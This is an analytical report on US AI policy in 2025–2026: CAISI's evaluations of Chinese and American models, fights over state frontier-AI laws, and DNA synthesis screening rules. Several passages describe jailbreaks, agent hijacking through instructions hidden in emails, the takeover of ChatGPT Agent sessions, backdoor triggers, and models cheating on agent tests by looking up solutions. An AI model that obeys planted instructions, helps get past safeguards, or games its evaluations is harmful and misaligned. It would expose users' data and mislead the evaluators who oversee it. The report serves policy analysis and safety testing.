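Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced AISI's new name on 3 June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", though AISI's standards were voluntary and had never limited anyone.

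The table compares his list of tasks with the ones AISI had received in 2023 and 2024.

| | AISI under Biden | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to test for | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; malicious behaviour by a model acting on its own; automated development of other dangerous models | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Access to companies' models | By voluntary agreement | By voluntary agreement |
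| Standards | Safety, security and testing of models; ways to authenticate AI-made content | Security of AI systems; help for industry in writing voluntary standards |
| Foreign models | Not among its main tasks | Compare them with American ones, track who uses them, and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Cooperate with its British counterpart | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and secure American dominance of AI standards |

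All three risks that Lutnick named had been on AISI's list. He left out autonomous behaviour, the part of AISI's work closest to loss of control. He also left out nuclear weapons, but this was not a change, since Biden had given nuclear testing to the Energy Department. Lutnick's department also dropped the word "safety", except when giving the institute's old name.

Lutnick probably left autonomy out of his "demonstrable" risks because it was not a priority for him, not because it is impossible to test. Evaluators can show that a model writes a working cyberattack, but they cannot show in advance that a model will escape its developer. They can, however, give a model a sealed-off computer and see whether it tries to copy itself elsewhere, and outside testers had done something similar with GPT-4. Lutnick's use of "such as" left CAISI free to keep working on autonomy.

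CAISI's tasks on foreign models were mostly new. One was to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. For example, a hospital might install a Chinese open-weight model that works normally until it receives a certain phrase, and then leaks patient records. Another task was to assess the state of international competition in AI. These are reasonable jobs for a government, but they use the same small pool of evaluators as tests for bioweapons knowledge.

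The renamed AI Safety Institute continued to test AI models. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. In January 2026, the House Science Committee (2026) described the institute as testing the most advanced American and foreign models.

The revocation of Biden's order did not cancel AISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, because the companies had made them with the institute and the order had not required them. By June 2026, Google, xAI and Microsoft had also submitted models for testing, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

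### What the Action Plan said about frontier models

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Trump's advisers Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed the introduction. The plan quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning in Paris that onerous regulation would paralyse the technology, and it tells agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI.

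In the plan, the administration criticized Biden's executive order because it "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This objection is to where the order might have led, and is similar to the one Andreessen and Horowitz had made. It is easier to defend than Trump's later claim that Biden had tried to "paralyze" the industry, because the reporting duty would have cost so little.

On page 22, the White House warned that the most powerful systems may soon pose "novel national security risks". It named cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommended that:

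- CAISI lead evaluations of frontier systems in partnership with their developers, with help from agencies that know about weapons and cyberattacks
- CAISI and the security agencies look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems
- agencies make it a priority to recruit leading AI researchers
- CAISI, the security agencies and research institutions build tests and keep them up to date.

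Most of this list would have fit Biden's AI policy, but the reasoning behind it is more distinctive. The White House argued that because America leads in AI, the dangers in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will have soon. Testing American models is therefore also a way to gather intelligence. If an American model can find flaws in the software that runs a power grid, the government has perhaps a year to fix them before a Chinese model can find them too.

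This is a good reason to test models, but it gives the government no reason to stop a release. The recommendations include no consequences for a bad test result. Biden's memorandum was only slightly stronger. It had AISI recommend fixes, but developers could ignore them.

The White House also encouraged open-weight models and left the decision to release them "fundamentally up to the developer". The plan's section on open models does not include the kind of monitoring that NTIA recommended in 2024.

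Other passages cover biosecurity, cyber defence and research on controlling AI systems. The edits to NIST's main framework on AI risk were fairly minor. The White House wanted to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but did not ask NIST to withdraw the framework.

### Was this safety work under another name?

Some supporters of frontier testing were relieved. In June 2025, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the change as a continuation of AISI's "core mission under a new name". The next month, Bullock's *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) praised the passage on evaluating frontier models, but added that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

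Carvao (2025) disagreed. He thought the new name marked a move away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" and towards speed and competitiveness.

MacKenzie's account fits the testing programme better. CAISI stayed within NIST and focused on the same main risks as AISI, and more companies submitted models to it than had signed agreements with AISI. Removing "safety" from the name may have helped the institute survive under officials who associated the word with censorship.

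But testing had always been voluntary, so its survival is little evidence of the government's power over companies that do not want to cooperate. The reporting duty was the part of Biden's policy that applied to those companies. It entitled the government to know who was training the largest models and how they protected the weights. After January 2025, the government depended on companies choosing to share this information. Taft's list of companies that had submitted models, which may be incomplete, does not include Meta.

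The loss was probably modest while the leading developers were willing to cooperate. It would matter much more if one of them stopped cooperating, or if a new developer began building frontier models without having dealt with CAISI.

### The order against state AI laws

California partly filled the gap with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect the following January. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same general threshold Biden used. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

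Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar law, New York's RAISE Act, in December 2025, shortly after Trump issued his order against state AI laws.

In July the White House said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state AI laws, although it wanted to withhold some federal money from states with burdensome ones. Trump went much further in his order of 11 December. He set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" ones within 90 days. States with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money.

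The only law the White House named in the order was Colorado's, which was about discrimination by algorithms. But three provisions could have affected SB 53 and the RAISE Act:

- The Commerce Department's list had to include laws that may force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.
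- Trump's advisers were to draft legislation overriding state laws that conflicted with his policy. He exempted child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI, but not catastrophic risk.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both work mainly by requiring companies to disclose information, so the first two provisions concerned their central requirements. Whether the laws violate the First Amendment is less clear. American courts often let states require companies to disclose plain facts about their products, but are more suspicious of requirements to express opinions. A developer's forecast of how its model might cause a catastrophe could arguably count as either fact or opinion.

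Trump could not cancel a state law without action by the courts, Congress or an agency with the legal authority, so California's law took effect on schedule.

### What the order achieved in 2026

Most of the agencies missed their deadlines. The Justice Department created its task force on 9 January, but the Commerce Department had not published its list by 22 June, more than three months after it was due, according to Andy Jung's commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF 2026). The Federal Communications Commission could not start its work on disclosure without the list.

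The task force's first success came in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state over its AI law on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The state agreed that same day to pause enforcement, and a court then blocked enforcement. Colorado had repealed the law by July, but a new federal proposal against "ideology" in state AI laws still used it as an example, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

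The case is weak evidence of how SB 53 would fare in court, because a ban on algorithmic discrimination raises different legal questions from a duty to publish safety plans. Jung also thinks the Justice Department would find it harder to win cases without a company as plaintiff.

Some Republicans wanted the administration to target frontier-safety laws too. In February, two House members asked the Commerce Department to put the RAISE Act on its list, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, wrote that the administration had cited the act as an example of a "woke" state law. That is a strange label for a law about mass-casualty risks, and it suggests that officials did not always distinguish rules on bias from rules on catastrophic risk.

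MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reported in *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) that the threat to broadband money influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills. Tech Policy Press (2026) judged that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws without greatly reducing the number of laws.

The administration did not stop states from regulating frontier models. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, Associated Press, June 2026) reported that legislators were still working on what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. By October, Illinois had joined California and New York in passing a frontier law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

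In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House nonetheless published a framework asking Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens".

The proposal most relevant to catastrophic risk came in June from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their draft would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, it would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them.

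This trade might improve safety if the federal duties were at least as strong as California's, since they would apply to developers everywhere. If they were weaker, Congress would be suspending the stronger rules just as models were becoming more dangerous. A House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft as a basis for talks, and Anthropic argued that any override of state law should be narrow. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

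## What have federal evaluators tested, and what did they find?

Federal evaluators published tests of two American models in late 2024 and have published six evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. They found that the Chinese models were several months behind the best American ones. But the strongest Chinese models can carry out parts of a cyberattack, and their safeguards do little to prevent it. The public knows much less about what evaluators have found in unreleased American models, which AISI originally set out to test.

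### Two American models in 2024

AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. AISI would work with both companies on measuring and reducing risks, and would suggest safety improvements.

The institute published two tests that year, both with UK AISI, its British counterpart. The first examined an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute* calls it the first joint evaluation by the two governments. The institutes tested the model's biology, hacking and software skills. They also tried to get past its safeguards and mostly succeeded, using publicly available jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model ignore its rules).

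In December they published tests of OpenAI's o1 on biology, hacking and software. On Cybench, a set of 40 public hacking puzzles, o1 solved 45% and the best of the other models solved 35%. The evaluators had only a short time with each model, so they could have missed abilities that better prompts or tools would bring out. The scores are now largely out of date, as GPT-5 solved 73.5% of Cybench in a later federal test.

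### The interagency taskforce

In November 2024 the Commerce Department announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce, which AISI chaired. Its members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. They were to share expertise and jointly test models for nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and military risks.

There is little public record of the taskforce. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses CAISI's newest name, says the centre works on tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, but does not mention the taskforce. CAISI has credited unnamed federal agencies with helping to build some of its private benchmarks. The cooperation has therefore continued in some form, and may have produced classified results. The National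 Security Agency has its own classified benchmark under Trump's June 2026 order.

### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025, two months after the Action Plan asked for such work. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

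CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a job. For example, a user asks the agent to summarise the day's emails, and one of them contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details. R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

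These ratios depend heavily on the attacks chosen. In a January 2025 study, AISI raised the success rate of hijacking attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81% by writing new ones. A good result for an American model therefore means only that it resisted the attacks CAISI tried. The jailbreak figures measure whether a model will answer, not whether its answer would help a criminal.

In December CAISI published the results of testing Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on eight benchmarks. It judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in cyber and mathematics. This seems a little ungenerous, because Kimi scored 50.5% to DeepSeek's 36.7% on CVE-Bench, where models exploit known flaws in web software, although the two tied at 40% on Cybench. Kimi also narrowly beat GPT-5 on one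 of the two mathematics tests.

CAISI found that Kimi followed Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. In the first month after Kimi's release, users downloaded it a tenth as often as they had downloaded DeepSeek R1 in its first month.

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

The table gives one cyber result from each of the first five evaluations of Chinese models. Cybench and CTF-Archive-Diamond both consist of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model has to break into a deliberately flawed program and retrieve hidden text.

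| Chinese model | Published | Test | Its result | Leading American result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | Cybench | 40% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Cybench | 40% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39% | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32-step simulated network attack | Step 17 on average | Step 28.5 on average |

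For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) turned results from many tests into a single estimate, that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from the statistics of school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With that 460-point gap, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI found that DeepSeek performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

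This average hides large differences between subjects. DeepSeek scored 97% on one mathematics test, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but less than half of GPT-5.5's score on the hacking puzzles. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a sample of the puzzles. The lag also depends partly on CAISI's decision to give equal weight to cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

DeepSeek's own results put the model only about two months behind. CAISI had good reasons to prefer its own figure, because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some were private, so developers could not have trained on their answers. But CAISI's chart comparing its results with DeepSeek's includes only benchmarks on which DeepSeek trailed, which exaggerates the contrast.

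Cheating is a problem for all of these scores, because it could inflate an American model's score as easily as a Chinese model's. In December 2025, CAISI published an account of how models cheat on tests of AI agents. A model might, for instance, look up the published solution to a puzzle instead of solving it.

### Open-weight models and cyberattack in 2026

The next three evaluations focused more on cyber abilities. On 17 July NIST (2026) released a report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it in June. Its overall abilities were similar to those of an American model from six months earlier, and its cyber abilities were similar to those of one from four months earlier.

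The hardest cyber test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model gets a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21% of the available marks. Opus 4.8 scored 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%.

GLM-5.2's safeguards depended on how the user phrased a request. CAISI gave it 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. It never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which called for working attacks without stating a malicious purpose, so an attacker could get help by leaving the purpose out.

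CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the result does not show that GLM-5.2 would help someone make a weapon. A better test would measure uplift, meaning how much more people can do with a model than without it, but the published evaluations of Chinese models did not do this. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for testing uplift.

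The safeguard comparison was slightly uneven. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters on, but tested GLM-5.2 without filters because someone running it on their own computers would not have them. The comparison reflects how people would use the models, but does not show which developer trained its model better. CAISI also did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals removed.

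CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the deadline it had set for releasing the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21% a few days earlier, so differences of two or three points probably don't mean much. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious kind of attack. The leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

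The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access to the network.

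This was the most worrying result so far for an open-weight model, but the simulated network was an easy target. It had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a path to the end. The institutes called their results preliminary and based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

CAISI's September assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, found that it had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In simulated tests by the same researchers, who work at Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never got past those of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains commercially from such a comparison, but the result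 is consistent with what CAISI had found for GLM-5.2.

### Did the evaluations serve trade rivalry?

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced CAISI's DeepSeek results, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, argued soon afterwards that the report was a political attack presented as science and that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware. CAISI also measured prices, downloads and agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives, which matter to trade and diplomacy but have little to do with catastrophic risk.

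The best reply is that CAISI has also published results that don't fit this message. In September 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By May 2026 it was reporting that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models, and that none of the 31 public attacks CAISI tried had worked.

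Evaluators outside the US government have reached similar conclusions about the gap. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Barry used GLM-5.3 to estimate the lag. UK AISI ran cyber tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and also describes a "cyber gap" for open-weight models.

Safety is also a reason to test these models, because defenders need to know what an open-weight model can do, whichever country it came from.

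The measurements therefore look sound, and the criticism applies better to the choice of what to publish. Every evaluation of a particular model that NIST lists for the centre since its June 2025 renaming is of a Chinese model, with American models included for comparison. The public can read that GLM-5.2 never refused to build an exploit, but has no comparable federal report on a new American model before its release, of the kind published for o1.

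### Staff, money and access

Congress gave AISI at most $10 million to start, far less than the £100 million the British government initially gave its own institute. AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office.

CAISI then received a lot more work. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)* counts 17 tasks from the Action Plan and, as of April 2026, six technical teams, including ones for cyber, chemical and biological risks, and the security of agents. CAISI has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, evaluate AI that agencies might buy, and it has a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined.

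CAISI still depends on the companies for access to American models, and at least five had submitted models by June 2026. NIST describes the agreements as voluntary and the centre's own evaluations as unclassified.

Companies that do take part can give CAISI more access than ordinary customers get. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI measured the abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer layer of safeguards switched off. This is valuable because when a model refuses to answer, evaluators learn little about what someone who stole it could do with it. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already released all three models, at least to selected users, so the report doesn't show how early CAISI gets access to new models.

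OpenAI has provided the clearest public example since 2024 of federal testing changing an American product. In September 2025 it said that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users. CAISI could take control of the agent's computer session about half the time by combining the flaws with a hijacking attack. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

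## How has policy on AI-enabled biological weapons changed?

The Biden and Trump administrations both tried to prevent AI-enabled biological attacks mainly by controlling who can buy custom DNA. Biden's 2024 framework let suppliers vouch for their own checks. Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and his administration issued it in November 2026, 15 months late. The new policy is stricter than Biden's, but it covers only buyers with federal research funding and will not take full effect until October 2027.

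### Two worries and one bottleneck

Chat models might help people with little training make known biological hazards. Biological design tools, which are models trained on data such as DNA sequences and protein structures, might help experts create new ones. A tool that can propose a protein to treat a disease might also be able to propose a harmful one.

The developer of a chat model can train it to refuse dangerous requests and filter its answers. These safeguards are harder to apply to biological design tools, because academic groups build many of these tools cheaply and publish them for anyone to download. This difficulty is probably one reason Biden's reporting requirement had a lower compute threshold for biological models.

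With either kind of system, someone eventually has to turn information into physical material. Laboratories often order custom DNA from specialised companies, which can check what is in an order and who placed it before shipping it. The check works the same way whether the buyer got help from a chatbot, a design tool or a textbook. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a post for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, calls synthetic DNA and RNA "an outstanding biotech governance chokepoint". Officials call the checks nucleic acid synthesis screening.

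### What the 2023 order set in motion

The duty to report test results was the only biological rule for AI companies in Biden's 2023 executive order. The order's other biological tasks went to agencies:

- The Department of Homeland Security had to assess how people could misuse AI to make CBRN weapons, and how AI could help counter them.
- The Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.
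- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had to write a framework for screening DNA orders.
- NIST had to work with industry on technical standards for screening, and Homeland Security had to plan how to stress-test it.

The Department of Homeland Security finished its report in April 2024 and published it that June. The report concluded that AI could make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks easier to plan and carry out for people at all levels of skill. It also found weaknesses in existing US rules on biological and chemical security, and said wider use of AI could make those weaknesses more dangerous. This second finding supports fixing the rules even if AI helps attackers only a little.

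The National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025, two months after Trump revoked the order that had called for it. The study looked mainly at biological design tools, and its findings were fairly reassuring. The tools could design relatively simple things, such as individual molecules, but none could design a virus from scratch, partly because there was too little suitable data to train a tool to do so. Someone would still have to make and test any design in a laboratory.

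Part of this looked dated within six months. In September 2025, scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, which is close to what the Academies had said no tool could do. These viruses do not infect people, and the scientists had excluded human viruses from the training data.

### The 2024 screening framework

The government first issued guidance on screening in 2010, as a voluntary best practice. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) updated that guidance, and OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) built on the update.

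Suppliers screened orders themselves, comparing each one with "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. They also had to assess every customer's identity and verify that anyone ordering such a sequence had a legitimate use for it. They could skip the check for legitimate use if the sequence posed no known risk.

Under the framework, suppliers were to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA or RNA, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The length was due to fall to 50 on 13 October 2026. An order of 120 nucleotides would have gone unchecked under the first rule but not the second.

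OSTP has no power to regulate DNA companies, so it tried to influence them through their customers. Agencies that fund research were to require recipients of federal life sciences money to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. A supplier that refused to screen could still operate, but it would lose the business of most American universities. The framework also covered makers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

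The framework's weak point was verification. A supplier showed that it complied by publishing a statement signed by an authorized company representative and renewing it every year, but a careless supplier could sign the same statement as a careful one. OSTP also gave federally funded researchers until April 2025 to comply, so the requirement had barely begun to apply when Trump ordered a new one.

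### The May 2025 order and the Action Plan

On 5 May 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which does not mention AI. The order is mostly about gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous. Trump accused Biden of allowing this research with too little oversight and said COVID-19 had revealed the risk.

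Trump gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to revise or replace the screening framework. He wanted a "commonsense approach" and screening that was "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". His order also added penalties, so a grant recipient that broke the rules could immediately lose its federal funding and be ineligible for new life sciences grants for up to five years.

Trump also addressed the main gap in Biden's approach, which did not cover privately funded buyers. He gave OSTP until 1 November 2025 to produce a strategy that included screening in "non-federally funded settings" and to propose any legislation the strategy needed.

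The order had costs for legitimate science. It came one day before a separate Biden policy on risky pathogen research was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In its NIH's *Implementation Update*, the National Institutes of Health told researchers to pause any work that met Trump's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research* placed the order in a bipartisan tradition of biosecurity policy but warned that it threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics. (NTI is a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.)

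The AI Action Plan of July 2025 reconnected screening to AI. It warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make pathogens and, besides tests of AI models, made two recommendations:

- Require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and enforce this rather than rely on voluntary statements.
- Set up a way for suppliers to share information about customers who may be fraudulent or malicious.

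The first recommendation directly addressed the weakness of the 2024 framework. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he wanted to use AI to verify compliance with the international ban on biological weapons.

### What applied while the revision was late?

OSTP missed its August 2025 deadline, and for the next 15 months it was unclear what researchers had to do. Trump's May 2025 order had told OSTP to replace the framework but did not say what applied in the meantime. In September 2026 a Health Department page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, still described the framework's requirements, under a notice that agencies would revise or replace them. But *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) treats the requirements as "countermanded" by the order.

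In practice, screening in this period depended largely on suppliers' goodwill. Responsible companies were already screening voluntarily, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. A supplier that dropped its checks to save money had little to fear from the government.

In a letter dated 24 June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked OSTP whether it was considering tighter rules on DNA synthesis and what new authority it needed from Congress. Trump had ordered OSTP to answer the second question by November 2025.

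According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the White House also released the companion policy on dangerous pathogen research about ten months late, in July 2026. The policy calls for monitoring AI dangers.

### The November 2026 policy

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. The table compares it with the 2024 framework, based on NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions.

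| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same |
| Length that triggers a check | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Proof that a supplier screens properly | The supplier's own signed statement | Use of a screener that NIST has verified, and a place on a public list of suppliers |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, and suppliers report unresolved concerns |
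| Benchtop synthesizers | Checks on who buys one | The machine must also refuse any job a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Penalties | Screening is a condition of funding | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility, and liability for fraud |

The 50-nucleotide trigger was already in Biden's schedule, so it is not a new tightening. The important change is that someone other than the supplier now checks the screening. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and red-team screeners and suppliers to see what they miss.

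The fraud penalty comes from the False Claims Act, under which people who cheat the government can owe three times its losses. A university that accepts a grant while knowingly buying from an unapproved supplier could face a claim much larger than the purchase. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control purchasing centrally.

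The agencies will phase in these requirements over 340 days, ending on 11 October 2027. As of December 2026, federally funded laboratories therefore do not yet have to meet most of them. The Health Department's 2023 guidance remains in place until the policy is fully in force.

Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". If NIST has not verified any screeners by October 2027, laboratories will have no approved suppliers to buy from, and the government will probably have to delay the requirement.

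Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought that the policy would make misuse harder but that a determined buyer might still get around the length limit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the benchtop rules apply only to new machines, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural pandemics.

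AI could also help people disguise a dangerous sequence from screening software. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, tested four screening tools that their makers had recently updated to detect such disguises. He found that two reliably caught AI-redesigned fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and the other two improved after upgrades. This suggests that the new standard is achievable, though Horvitz also thinks defenders urgently need methods that do not rely on comparing sequences.

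### How much does AI help a novice?

When Biden signed his order, officials had very little direct evidence on whether AI would help people carry out biological attacks. The first controlled studies came out in early 2024 and found no clear effect. In one, RAND had small teams plan simulated biological attacks over seven weeks, some with only the internet and others with a chat model as well. Independent experts rated the plans, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

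OpenAI ran a similar test with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could also use GPT-4, and the biologists with access got a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of 10 higher on accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Later models did much better on written tests. In April 2025 the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners published a test of practical virology problems. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialities. The next month, Anthropic reported a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet averaged 25%, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%.

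The most informative study is probably the one the nonprofit Active Site published in February 2026, because it tested whether people could succeed in a laboratory rather than whether they could produce a good plan. Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from mid-2025. The novices spent up to eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks relevant to making viruses. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet-only group.

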